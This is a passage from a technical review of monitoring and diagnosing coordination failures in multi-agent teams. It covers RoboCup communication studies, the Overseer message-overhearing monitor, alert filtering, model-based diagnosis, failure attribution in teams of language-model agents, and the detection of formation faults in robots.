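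Kaminka and Tambe used ATA to compare two of their own teams, ISIS'97 and ISIS'98, against a fixed opponent, Andhill'97. They turned off all communication between the players in about half of the games. ISIS'97 played about 15 games in each condition and ISIS'98 played 30. The table gives the mean ATA, in ticks, for two sub-teams of three players each.

| Sub-team | Without communication | With communication | Reduction |
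|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS'97 goalies | 32.80 | 5.79 | 27.01 |
| ISIS'97 defenders | 57.5 | 6.81 | 50.69 |
| ISIS'98 goalies | 13.28 | 3.65 | 9.63 |
| ISIS'98 defenders | 12.99 | 3.98 | 9.01 |

All four reductions are very unlikely to be due to chance. Communication made much more difference to ISIS'97, whose reduction was 2.8 times that of ISIS'98 for the goalies and 5.6 times for the defenders. Kaminka and Tambe attribute the difference to the ISIS'98 players' better knowledge of the field, which let each player pick the right plan more often without hearing from its teammates.

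The scores fit this explanation. Both teams lost to Andhill'97 on average, and without communication the average margin of defeat grew from 3.38 goals to 4.36 for ISIS'97 (p = 0.032) and from 1.53 to 2.13 for ISIS'98 (p = 0.13). The designer should therefore keep communication in ISIS'97. In ISIS'98, if messages used up scarce resources, removing them and working on something else seemed relatively safe. More generally, players can partly make up for knowing less about each other by knowing more about their surroundings.

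The advice about ISIS'98 is less certain than the advice about ISIS'97. Without communication, ISIS'98's margin of defeat still grew by 0.60 goals, compared with 0.98 for ISIS'97, and a p-value of 0.13 is not evidence that communication made no difference. A lower ATA also did not always accompany a better result. The ISIS'97 goalies with communication agreed faster than the ISIS'98 goalies without it (5.79 ticks against 13.28), yet ISIS'97 lost by more (3.38 goals against 2.13). A team can agree quickly on a poor plan or carry out a good plan badly. Kaminka and Tambe left open whether ATA correlates with performance.

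### Listening to a team's messages

Teamore had a complete record of every player's plans. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes work on a team that provided no such record and that nobody could watch directly. Its 11 to 20 agents carried out a simulated evacuation of civilians from a threatened area. Eight were helicopter pilots, and the others included a route planner, an agent that looked up enemy threats and an agent that took commands from a person. Four research groups had written these agents for other purposes, and the agents ran on computers spread across the country. A system called Teamcore joined them into a team by giving each one a proxy that ran STEAM. During trial runs, the operators sometimes had to telephone each other to find out whether the mission was going well.

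Kaminka and colleagues built Overseer, a monitor that infers the team's state from the roughly 100 routine messages STEAM sent in a 15-minute run. Regular reports from the 11 agents would have taken about 50,000 messages, and reporting only when an agent started or finished a plan would have taken about 2,000. Reporting would also have meant changing agents already installed at several laboratories each time the operators wanted to monitor something new.

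In a typical message, an agent reports that it has started or finished a named plan. Overseer treats every message as true, because it belongs to the team's own operator and the agents have no reason to deceive it. Monitoring is difficult because the agents send few messages, on average one for every 20 changes of state across the team. Even a true message can be ambiguous. For example, the landing plan occurs twice in the mission, once to pick people up and once to drop them off, and the message does not specify which.

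Overseer's first version followed each agent separately. For every plan in an agent's tree, it kept a probability that the agent was on that plan. Each step from a plan W to a possible next plan X had two numbers, estimated from earlier runs:

- π is the probability that an agent that has finished W goes on to X.
- μ is the probability that it sends a message when it takes that step.

When a message announces that the agent has started plan X, the new probability of X is proportional to the sum of b(W) × π × μ over every plan W that can come before X. The term b(W) is the probability that the agent had finished W but not yet started its next plan.

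When no message arrives, Overseer allows for unannounced changes by giving the agent a probability of 1 − e^(−λ) of finishing its current plan in each tick, where 1/λ is the plan's average duration. It then moves a share π × (1 − μ) of that probability to X. If agents always announce a step, μ is 1 and no probability moves until the message arrives.

On average, this version was right less than 4% of the time. Some agents rarely sent messages, and average durations predicted poorly when agents changed plans. Travelling plans, for instance, took from 15 seconds to almost two minutes, depending on the route.

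Accuracy improved when Kaminka and colleagues stopped treating the agents as independent and assumed that teammates keep to their joint plans. Overseer could then use a single message to update its estimate for the whole flight team. For example, if one transport helicopter announces that it has begun transport operations, Overseer infers that the other transports have begun too. Transport operations are part of a larger plan, manoeuvres at the landing zone, which the transports share with their escorts, so Overseer also infers that the escorts have reached the landing zone and begun escort operations.

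The same assumption lets Overseer draw inferences when no message arrives. Overseer can't easily predict which helicopter will reach the civilians first, but it can easily predict that one of them will and will then announce their location. Until that message arrives, Overseer can rule out all the plans that come after the announcement. Here, μ becomes the probability that at least one team member sends a message. Overseer learned these predictions by rote, recording which plans the agents announced during a run and expecting the same announcements later.

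Kaminka and colleagues tested the techniques on ten runs of 10 to 20 minutes, comparing Overseer's most likely hypothesis with the team's true state at 22 to 45 points in each. Assuming agreement and choosing at random among the remaining hypotheses raised accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points. Adding average durations raised it further. Adding predicted messages instead raised it even more in almost every run, because the predictions often left only one or two hypotheses. With all the techniques combined, accuracy ranged from 72% to 97% and averaged 84%.

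In two of the ten runs, using predicted messages helped less than using average durations. More agents had crashed or stopped responding in these runs. Overseer had learned its predictions from successful runs, and a team recovering from a failure sends different messages. Its predictions were least reliable when the team was in trouble, which is when an operator most needs to know the team's state.

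Overseer handled lost messages better. In three of the runs, Kaminka and colleagues hid a random 10% of the messages from it and lowered its confidence in each predicted message from 1 to 0.9. They repeated this three times for each run. Accuracy fell by less than 8% in two of the runs and by slightly more than 10% in the third, which was one of the two runs with many failures.

They also gave these three runs, with no messages hidden, to human monitors. Five novices received the printed messages, the plan tree, the team structure and the average durations. After each message, they wrote down what they thought the agents were doing. Their answers were correct about 60% of the time on average, and less than 70% even on their best run. Overseer beat a human expert on two runs, but the expert did much better on the third. The expert was Kaminka, who knew the system and had experience with the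 test runs. The novices' results show that the task is hard, but one expert and three runs are too few to establish that Overseer works at expert level.

### One plan tree for a large team

The assumption of agreement also keeps the computation small. The evacuation has about 40 team plans and 11 agents, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ possible combinations, but all the agents are on the same plan in only about 40 of them.

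Overseer's final algorithm, YOYO*, keeps one plan tree for the whole team, as Kaminka and Bowling's YOYO does. It labels each branch with the sub-team that may take it, so that transports and escorts can do different things under a shared plan. When a message arrives, YOYO* raises the probability of the announced plan and of the plans above it, then works back down the other branches to adjust its estimates for the other sub-teams. Each extra agent adds one node to a separate tree of sub-teams, whereas following each agent separately would take another copy of the entire plan tree for each one added.

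This saving seriously limits failure detection, because YOYO* cannot represent two members of the same sub-team on different team plans. In the second ModSAF failure, the scout called both attackers forward and one did not receive the message. A monitor using YOYO* would overhear the call and conclude that both attackers had joined the scout. It could discover the split only from a later message that contradicted this conclusion, and an attacker still waiting for the call would have no reason to send one.

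Kaminka and colleagues report that YOYO* can detect many disagreements with a few additional checks, but their accuracy figures measure how well Overseer followed the team. They don't count the failures it caught or missed. To test whether two agents agree, a monitor needs separate evidence about each. A monitor that overhears messages often has evidence about only one agent and infers the other's state by assuming that they agree.

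Direct observation can supply the missing evidence, but members of a large team often cannot see each other, as Kaminka and Bowling found in simulated soccer. Kaminka's 2009 paper *Detecting disagreements in large-scale multi-agent teams* gives new bounds on how many agents a team must monitor to guarantee that it detects a disagreement. When the members do the monitoring themselves, these bounds substantially reduce how many need to be in contact. The paper combines this result with YOYO.

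### Alerts that a human supervisor can use

A monitor that correctly detects failures can still be useless to a supervisor who has other work to do. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes a monitor designed for army operations that involve hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and adapted in about a week for a small team of robots. The agents already reported their positions or could easily carry GPS devices that did so, and the network could handle the traffic, so overhearing was unnecessary. The problem was too much information. A 90-minute simulated battle produced more than 45,000 events, and 13,000 of them remained after a first filter.

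The monitor compares these events with a machine-readable plan. Many of its checks cover a single agent, such as whether a unit is late or off its route. Others cover relationships between agents, including one for units that can no longer synchronise as planned and one for friendly units that endanger each other. For the last of these, Wilkins and colleagues used the boundaries that an army plan assigns to each unit. The monitor raises an alert when one unit is inside another's boundaries and within weapons range of it. Alerts based on weapons range alone would have been useless, because friendly units normally operate close together.

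Both kinds of check caught the same mistake in one simulation. At 07:58, a company's monitor reported that one of its platoons was 1,000 metres off its route. At 08:05, the same monitor warned that the platoon had come dangerously close to a platoon from another company, and the battalion's monitor independently gave the same warning. The per-agent check caught the mistake seven minutes earlier because the plan specified the platoon's route, but this check did not identify the other platoon at risk.

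Even a per-agent check may have to account for several agents when the "agent" is a squad of ten. If the squad is spread along a curved road, its members' average position may be a place where nobody is standing. One soldier at the destination may be enough to observe a valley, while an attack may need all ten. Wilkins and colleagues therefore tailored the location test to the mission, much as role similarity needs a measure for each task.

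To decide which results to pass on, they distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it helps someone make a decision. An alert also takes up attention, so even important news may have to wait if the supervisor is dealing with something more urgent. Conversely, an old fact can deserve a new alert if it bears on a coming decision and the supervisor may have forgotten it. Exact values would require probabilities and costs that nobody has, so the monitor uses adjustable rules of thumb:

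- A unit has to be 150 metres out of position or 30 seconds late before the monitor considers an alert.
- After an alert about a friendly unit, the monitor holds back similar alerts about that unit for 120 seconds. For hostile forces, the interval is 90 seconds.
- After 12 minutes, an alert expires. The monitor then stops counting on the supervisor to remember it.
- The monitor can merge related alerts about several subordinate units into one alert about their parent unit.

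The right delay also depends on who receives the alert. When a robot loses sight of a target it is chasing, its controller needs the alert immediately so the robot can start searching. The human supervisor needs the alert only if the robot fails to find the target again within a set time.

In the 90-minute battle, the battalion's monitor gave 73 alerts, or about one every 74 seconds. A company's monitor gave 36 and a platoon's gave 7. Wilkins and colleagues and their military experts judged that the system had reported every important situation and that less than 10% of the alerts were not worth giving. They contrast this with a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a true alert can be unwanted. Some of the experts had helped develop the system, and the evaluation did not measure how real commanders responded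 to the alerts. Wilkins and colleagues acknowledge that they have no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would make a commander switch the monitor off.

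## Working out which agent broke the relationship

In Wilkins and colleagues' simulated battle, a warning that two friendly platoons had come dangerously close did not show which one was in the wrong place. The supervisor could tell only because a per-agent check had already compared one platoon with its planned route. Without a reference like that, any of the agents involved in a broken relationship could be at fault.

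*Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2005) proposes a systematic way to list the agents that may have caused a failure. It adapts model-based diagnosis, in which an engineer feeds a machine's known inputs into a model of it, compares the predicted outputs with the real ones, and looks for faulty parts that would explain the difference. In a team, the inputs are often unknown. If a robot's radio fails, an observer who doesn't know that a teammate sent it a message has no reason to expect a reaction. The method therefore uses only the agents' actions and the relationships that should hold between them.

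### From broken relationships to lists of suspects

The method covers concurrence, which requires two agents to take particular actions at the same time, and mutual exclusion, which forbids it. For example, two scout robots must search for a casualty together, and a paramedic robot must not begin treatment while either scout is still searching. The designer records these rules in a coordination graph, where each node is an action one agent can take and each edge is a rule about two actions.

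During a mission, the monitor compares the agents' actions with these rules and builds a conflict graph, in which each node is an agent and an edge joins two agents when a rule between them has been broken. At least one agent on each edge must be at fault. A diagnosis is therefore a minimal vertex cover of the graph, which is a set of agents that includes at least one end of every edge and would no longer do so if any agent were removed.

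Suppose four robots, A, B, C and D, have to move and stop together, and the designer has written this down as three rules: A must match B, A must match C, and C must match D. A and D are moving, but B and C have stopped, which breaks all three rules. No robot is involved in all three, so at least two must be at fault:

| Suspects | Explain A–B? | Explain A–C? | Explain C–D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | yes | no |
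| A and C | yes | yes | yes |
| A and D | yes | yes | yes |
| B and C | yes | yes | yes |
| B and D | yes | no | yes |
| C and D | no | yes | yes |

Three pairs of agents, {A,C}, {A,D} and {B,C}, each explain all the broken relationships, and any larger set that does so contains one of these pairs. The relationship check gives no reason to prefer one pair over the others.

Kalech and Kaminka's stricter version, abductive diagnosis, also requires that the suspects could have repaired the situation by acting differently. This rules out {A,C}. If only A and C are at fault, B was right to stop and D was right to keep moving, but then no choice of actions for A and C satisfies all three rules. The other two pairs meet the requirement. Either all four robots should have stopped and A and D are at fault, or all four should be moving and B and C are at fault.

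The stricter test does not always help. Suppose the same three rules are mutual exclusions, because the robots' radios interfere with each other, and all four robots are transmitting. A and C could repair this by going silent, but so could A and D or B and C, so all three diagnoses remain.

The diagnosis with the fewest agents is not always the best. In an example with six agents, Kalech and Kaminka found one diagnosis with two agents and two diagnoses with three agents each. Only the two-agent diagnosis failed the stricter test.

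A diagnosis can also include an agent that did not malfunction. Kalech and Kaminka, for example, count a message lost in transit as a fault in the receiver.

### Evidence that narrows the list

Choosing between {A,D} and {B,C} requires knowing whether the robots should be moving, which a record of their last order would show. More relationships can also help. Suppose a fifth robot, E, has to match A and is also moving. The choice is then between {A,D,E} and {B,C}, and the smaller set looks more likely to be at fault. But this is only a majority vote, which gives the wrong answer if most of the team made the same mistake.

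*Coordination Diagnostic Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2008) suggests counting how many agents contradict each agent's beliefs. The more agents contradict an agent, the more likely that agent is to be wrong. This gives a tie among the four robots, because two others contradict each one. Counting broken rules instead would misleadingly point to A and C, which are each involved in two, even though the stricter test ruled out that pair.

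A record of earlier actions can show which agent changed first, but not which one was right. In the original way-point failure, the attacker that changed plans was right.

These kinds of evidence fit the divisions in *Model-Based Diagnosis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Kalech and Natan, 2022), which organises twenty years of research. It sorts methods by whether they diagnose faults in the agents' plans or in their coordination, whether one agent does the diagnosis or the agents share it, and whether they use a single observation or behaviour over time. For example, a robot that drops a crate has a fault in its part of the plan, even if every robot agrees on what it should be doing. The 2005 method diagnoses coordination faults, with one agent doing the diagnosis from a single observation.

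### Messages against computation

The simplest search tries every agent alone, then every pair, then every set of three, skipping any set that contains a diagnosis it has already found. With n suspects there are up to 2ⁿ sets, which is 16 for four robots but more than a million for 20. Kalech and Kaminka showed that both versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The list of diagnoses can also become unmanageable. If ten separate pairs of agents each break a rule, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal diagnoses. A later paper, *Diagnosis of coordination failures*, says the earlier methods work only for small groups because they express coordination as rules about two agents at a time.

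Agents can share the search, but then they have to exchange messages. Kalech, Kaminka and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Diagnosis of Multi-Robot Coordination Failures Using Distributed CSP Algorithms* with a team of 4 real Sony Aibo robot dogs and simulated teams of 7 and 10. A mission commander told team leaders when to go and stop, and each leader had two followers that watched it through cameras. The 13 test failures included lost orders and followers that wrongly thought their leader had stopped.

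All four methods look for combinations of actions that satisfy every rule, then suspect the robots whose real actions differ. Two of the methods find every such combination, either during the failure or in advance, and the other two stop after finding one. In asynchronous backtracking, the robots have a fixed ranking, and each adjusts its proposed action to fit the proposals of those ranked above it. In stochastic search, a robot that could satisfy more rules by changing its proposal changes it with a set probability. The message and time figures below are averages for ten robots, and the error rates cover all the experiments.

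| Method | Diagnoses found | Messages | Time (cycles) | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search during the failure | all minimal ones | 723 | 2,620 | – |
| Full search in advance | all minimal ones | 90 | 71 | – |
| Asynchronous backtracking | one | 20 | 30 | 28% |
| Stochastic search | one | 190 | 216 | 46% |

Asynchronous backtracking used few resources because most robots were still behaving correctly, so a combination that satisfied the rules was only a few changes away. Stochastic search could move away from such a combination, and it found no diagnosis in 33% of experiments. Searching in advance works well if the rules never change.

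The full searches have no error rate because they list the possible sets of faulty robots and leave someone else to choose between them. When one follower in a team of four wrongly stopped, the list offered either that follower alone or the other three robots together. No method could detect two of the 13 failures, because the robot stopped for a mechanical reason while its selected action was still "go", which broke no rule.

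The diagnosing agent can find out why agents disagree by asking what they believe. Kalech and Kaminka (2007), in *On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents*, compared two ways of doing this. In the first, agents report every belief behind their current plan. In the second, the diagnosing agent uses plan recognition to infer what each teammate might believe, then asks the questions that best divide the remaining possibilities.

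They tested six combinations of these techniques on simulated ModSAF teams of 2 to 36 pilots, with 33,000 tests of each. In one case, a scout and 19 attackers were flying together when eight of the attackers switched to waiting at the way-point:

| Method | Messages about beliefs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All agents report to each other | 912 | 2 ms |
| Every agent that noticed the failure asks questions | 608 | 23 ms |
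| All agents report to one agent | 46 | 2 ms |
| One agent asks questions | 30 or 31 | 25 ms |

Having a single agent do the diagnosis saved far more messages than asking clever questions. Asking questions also took longer, because the time to work out possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of beliefs. Choosing the agent that would need the fewest questions saved one message compared with picking an agent in advance.

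The table leaves out the messages that announce the failure. Unless one broadcast can reach the whole team, each of the 20 agents has to tell the other 19, which adds 380 messages to every method except the one in which the agents that noticed the failure ask questions. That method still takes 608 messages, while using a single diagnosing agent takes about 410 instead of about 30.

In this case, the diagnosis was that eight attackers believed they had reached the way-point and the other 12 pilots did not. If, as Kaminka and Tambe assume, sensors never report a way-point that isn't there, the minority was right.

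In Kalech and Kaminka's 2008 paper, questioning took 160 messages for a team of 150 agents, and reporting took 460. They reduced the computation by grouping agents with the same role and plan and diagnosing one representative of each group, so the number of comparisons depends on the number of groups instead of the number of agents. This worked well in ModSAF, which had two roles and four plans. In an artificial test with nine roles and nine plans, which allow up to 81 groups, grouping was slower than questioning for teams of up to 132 agents.

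### Finding the culprit in a team of language-model agents

With language-model agents, the harness can supply the trace, but interpreting it is difficult. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the task of identifying, from the trace of a failed run, which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive mistake.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, an algorithm had assembled a team for the specific question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents with specialised jobs such as browsing the web and reading files. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the decisive step in each run, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They were unsure about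 15% to 30% of their initial answers and settled these by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o do the same task by reading the whole log at once, by judging one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and judging one step at a time was best for finding the step, with 14.2%. These figures are averages over both kinds of team and over trials with and without the correct answer to the question given to GPT-4o. For the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero.

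By August 2026, the results were much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) used one language model to turn the log into a graph, then a second to look for the mistake. Each node is one agent's action, with its input and output. A link shows that a later action reused something from an earlier one in a way connected to the failure. The second model follows these links backwards from a suspicious action and moves the blame to an earlier one only if the log supports it. The paper compares this method with others, including CHIEF, which organises the log into a hierarchy of causes. The table shows accuracy when the model is not given the correct answer to the question.

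| Method and model | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time, GPT-4o | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving, GPT-4o | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Whole log, Claude Opus 5 | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
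| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| Influence graph, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

In 2025, all three methods were worse than guessing at finding the step in the generated teams' logs, which have at most ten steps. Most of the improvement since then came from better models. Reading the whole log with Claude Opus 5 instead of GPT-4o added 33 percentage points, and the influence graph added another 9. For the hand-built team, the graph beat reading the whole log by only four of the 58 runs.

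The graph helps most when the mistake comes late in the log. With the older Claude Sonnet 4, it raised accuracy from 10.8% to 40.5% for mistakes at the fifth step or later.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) describes a method that runs the failed task repeatedly and compares which agents and actions appear in each run. In the comparison by Bakish and colleagues, this method found the right step in 41.4% of the hand-built team's runs, more than any other method, but in only 23.8% of the generated teams' runs. It had access to the correct answer in both cases.

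### What the attribution scores measure

Naming the right agent is much easier than finding its mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given whole logs, named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built team's runs but found the right step in only 6.9%. A developer could still use such results to decide which agent to improve. Across all the hand-built team's runs, each of Zhang and colleagues' three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault.

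A method can also score well by learning where in a log mistakes usually occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone. On the hand-built team's logs, *StepFinder* (2026), a small trained model, was more than three times as accurate as judging one step at a time. But it is designed to favour early steps, so some of its advantage may come from where the labelled mistakes fall.

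The right answer also depends on the definition of blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the right answer is the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Suppose a planner gives a wrong instruction at step 2, and a reviewer who could have caught it approves the result at step 5. In Who&When, the right answer would be the planner, because correcting step 2 would have saved the run. In the other benchmark, it would be the reviewer, because the run could still have succeeded until step 5.

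Newer benchmarks are larger and more varied. Who&When Pro has 1,750 text-only runs by teams. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests on these but not on the benchmark's single-agent runs, where attribution accuracy is already near its maximum. Researchers deliberately inserted some of the errors in Who&When Pro, and *BLADE* (2026) removes metadata that would reveal where they are. Aegis-Bench, which *ASCon* (2026) uses, has more than 9,000 runs and allows several agents to be at fault in the same run, as Kalech and Kaminka's diagnoses do.

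### Whether stated relationships help to assign blame

An influence graph shows relationships between agents' work, which a model infers after the failure. These relationships show what one agent took from another, not what the team had agreed to do. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bakish and colleagues gave the diagnosing model a list of relationships the team was supposed to maintain, so their results do not directly show whether such a list would improve attribution.

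Some indirect evidence suggests that checking relationships would help find the agent at fault. A broken relationship narrows the search to the agents involved, and Zhang and colleagues found that a narrower search helps. When GPT-4o first picked a suspect from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps, its accuracy in finding the faulty step rose from 7.9% to 12.3% on the hand-built team's runs, even though it picked the wrong suspect 43% of the time. A harness that records when a relationship broke would also give the model a place in the log to start looking.

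Some relationships make it easier than others to tell which agent is at fault, because blame depends on each agent's duty or on a record of what happened. A role dependency gives each agent a different duty. If a programmer agent may merge code only after a reviewer has approved it, and it merges code with no approval on record, the programmer is the obvious suspect, unless the approval was lost. If two agents must work from the same version of a specification and don't, either could be at fault until someone checks which version is current. Either could also be at fault when two agents break mutual exclusion by editing the same file at once. If the harness recorded which agent locked the file first, the other agent is at fault.

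Many failures involve no broken relationship to trace back from. If an agent misreads a web page and its teammates correctly use what it reports, the final answer is wrong even though every handover followed the rules. Tracing an influence graph may still lead back to the misreading, but checking a list of required relationships would not.

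## Robots that must hold a formation or meet on schedule

A formation is easier to check than a joint plan because a monitor can measure the distance between two robots without inferring what either is trying to do. It is harder to decide how far out of place a robot must be before the error counts as a failure.

*Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* (Khalastchi and Kalech, 2019) surveys how finding faults in a team differs from finding them in one robot. When a single robot fails, the fault lies in one of its own parts, such as a motor, a sensor or a piece of software, but a team can perform badly even when every robot works. In one of the paper's examples, robots are collecting objects, and a faulty plan leaves one robot idle while two others search the same area and get in each other's way. The same symptoms could also appear if the idle robot had wrongly reported that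 it was busy, or if the other two had lost radio contact.

Methods designed for teams of software agents often don't work for robots, which have unreliable sensors, little spare computing power and little time to react. Each added robot brings more data to process and more ways for coordination to fail, but it also brings another observer. A robot whose odometer shows no progress cannot tell whether the odometer has failed or the robot is stuck. Khalastchi and Kalech describe a system in which a teammate resolves this by reporting what it sees.

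### Measuring a formation

Let pᵢ be the position of robot i, and let dᵢⱼ be the offset that robot i should keep from robot j. The formation residual for the two robots is the length of the difference between their actual and required offsets:

rᵢⱼ = |pᵢ − pⱼ − dᵢⱼ|.

The monitor raises an alarm when a residual exceeds a threshold.

Suppose four robots must hold a square with 10-metre sides. Robot 1 is in the south-west corner, robot 2 in the south-east, robot 3 in the north-east and robot 4 in the north-west. Robot 3 drifts 1 metre to the east. The offsets below are in metres, with east first and north second.

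| Pair | Required offset | Actual offset | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (−10, 0) | (−10, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | (−10, −10) | (−11, −10) | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | (0, −10) | (0, −10) | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, −10) | (−1, −10) | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | (10, −10) | (10, −10) | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | (10, 0) | (11, 0) | 1 |

Robot 3 belongs to all three pairs with a high residual, so the explanation involving the fewest robots is that it drifted alone. However, the table would look the same if robots 1, 2 and 4 had all drifted 1 metre west. If robots 3 and 4 drifted east together, four residuals would rise, and the monitor could not identify which half of the team had moved.

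Real position readings are noisy. Suppose each robot's reading has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres along each axis. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14 metres, along each axis. A threshold of three standard deviations, 0.42 metres, catches the 1-metre drift almost every time, but catches a 0.3-metre drift in only about a quarter of readings.

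A threshold of three standard deviations also gives false alarms more often than the familiar figure of 0.3%. That figure applies to errors along one axis, but the residual combines errors along two, so a healthy pair exceeds the threshold in e^(−9/2), or 1.1%, of readings. With six pairs, that is one false alarm every 15 readings on average. With 500 drones there are 124,750 pairs, and comparing them all would produce about 1,400 false alarms per reading. Waiting until all of a robot's residuals rise together prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect, because a single bad position reading affects all of them at once.

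Averaging several readings reduces both kinds of error, but it delays the alarm. With nine readings, the standard deviation falls to a third, and a threshold of 0.14 metres detects the 0.3-metre drift almost every time. Averaging doesn't reduce a measurement error that stays the same from one reading to the next.

The required offsets change as the formation moves. In Khalastchi and Kalech's example, aircraft turn left in a tight formation, and the rightmost has to fly faster and higher than the leftmost. If two robots 10 metres apart turn correctly by 7 degrees and the monitor still uses their old offset, the residual is 2 × 10 × sin(3.5°), or 1.2 metres, and causes a false alarm. The team may also change shape on purpose, for example from an arrowhead to a column. The monitor needs the team's intended formation at each moment, and the robots have to switch at the same time. If the rightmost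 aircraft drifts away during the turn, its controls may be faulty or the leader's command may have reached it late.

### What the residual cannot detect

If all four robots drift by the same amount c, the residuals don't change:

(pᵢ + c) − (pⱼ + c) − dᵢⱼ = pᵢ − pⱼ − dᵢⱼ.

A monitor that checks only the robots' positions relative to each other could miss a steady wind carrying a whole square formation into a wall, because the wind moves every robot equally and their offsets stay correct. But comparing positions helps when an error in satellite positioning shifts two neighbouring robots' readings equally. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the error, so the monitor can measure their offset more accurately than either robot's position.

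A per-agent check that compares each robot's position with its planned position would detect the shared drift. It would also detect robot 3's drift, and more sensitively, because it involves only one robot's noise, so three standard deviations would be 0.3 metres instead of 0.42. When every robot has a planned position and a working sensor, the formation residual is the weaker check for finding a single drifted robot.

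The residual becomes necessary when a robot's position sensor is wrong. Suppose robot 3's sensor reads 1 metre too far west. Its controller steers until the reading matches the plan, which puts the robot 1 metre too far east. The per-agent check passes because the reading matches the plan. If a monitor calculates the residual from the four robots' reported positions, the residual is zero for the same reason, even though the formation is wrong. Detecting the error requires a separate measurement of the real distance between robots, such as one from a neighbour's camera or laser.

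### Two robots pushing one box

Robots that are physically connected pose another problem, because a fault in one soon changes how the others behave. Daigle, Koutsoukos and Biswas, in *Distributed Diagnosis of Coupled Mobile Robots*, a study from 2006, had two wheeled robots push a box in a straight line at 0.1 metres per second. Each robot measured the speed of its left and right wheels, its heading and its distance from a wall. The robots exchanged their distances by radio, and each one set its speed to

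v = 0.1 + g × (other robot's distance − own distance),

where g determines how strongly it reacts. A robot that falls behind speeds up, and one that gets ahead slows down.

This rule hides faults from a formation check. Suppose a weak motor limits robot 1 to 0.05 metres per second. Robot 2 pulls ahead until the rule slows it to the same speed. If g is 1 per second, the gap settles at 5 centimetres. The box is moving at half speed, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.42 metres would never raise an alarm.

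Daigle and colleagues had each robot compare its own readings with predictions from a mathematical model. The model used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. The robot detected a fault when the average of the latest differences was further from zero than noise and model errors could explain. It then checked whether each reading was above or below its prediction and compared this pattern with those that different faults should produce.

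The patterns alone could not always show which robot had failed. A weak left motor on robot 1 makes robot 2 slow down too, and a weak left motor on robot 2 does the same to robot 1. If all four wheels are slow and both distances are shorter than expected, either robot's left motor could be at fault.

Daigle and colleagues solved this by using the order in which the readings changed. The robots affected each other only through the distances they exchanged, so a fault had to show up in the faulty robot's readings before it could influence the other robot. In one test, they made robot 1's right wheel fail completely:

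| Time after the fault | Change in the readings | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | Robot 1's right wheel slows | Robot 1 identifies its right motor as faulty |
| 0.4 seconds | Robot 1's heading changes | – |
| 0.5 seconds | Robot 1's left wheel slows | – |
| 0.7 seconds | Robot 1's distance falls short | Robot 2 rules out a fault of its own |
| 1.6 seconds | Robot 2's wheels slow | – |
| 3.2 seconds | Robot 2's distance falls short | – |

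The method correctly identified all 17 faults in the tests within half a second. The faults included motors that stopped or lost speed, wheel sensors that missed at least 20% of their counts, and a laser that was off by 40 millimetres. The robots needed no extra messages, because they were already exchanging the distance information. The test conditions were favourable, though, because Daigle and colleagues introduced the faults through software, one at a time and always in robot 1, and the radio lost less than 0.1% of its data packets. They give no count of false alarms during normal running, so the results don't show how often the method would interrupt a healthy team.

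In every test, the first abnormal reading came from the faulty robot itself, so detection was close to checking each robot separately, although the predictions also used the other robot's distance. Knowing how the robots were connected helped more with identifying the faulty robot, because it kept robot 2 from classifying its own correct reaction as a fault.

Another box-pushing experiment compared monitoring the team as a whole with monitoring each robot separately. Li and Parker's program SAFDetection groups the robots' sensor readings into states and learns from normal runs how likely each state is to follow another. It does this without a model of the robots. During a mission, it raises an alarm when the readings depart from the learned pattern. According to Khalastchi and Kalech's survey, Li and Parker disrupted the robots' communication and found that the program detected more faults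 when it treated the team as one large robot than when it monitored each robot separately. The survey doesn't give the size of the difference. Monitoring each robot separately could miss a fault in which one robot pushes while the other waits, because both actions are normal for a single robot. Monitoring the team could detect it, because that combination may never occur in a normal run.

Li and Parker (2009) acknowledge that the original program, which treats the team as one robot, does not scale well to large teams. *Distributed sensor analysis for fault detection in tightly-coupled multi-robot team tasks* presents a distributed version to address this.

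### Robots that must see each other on schedule

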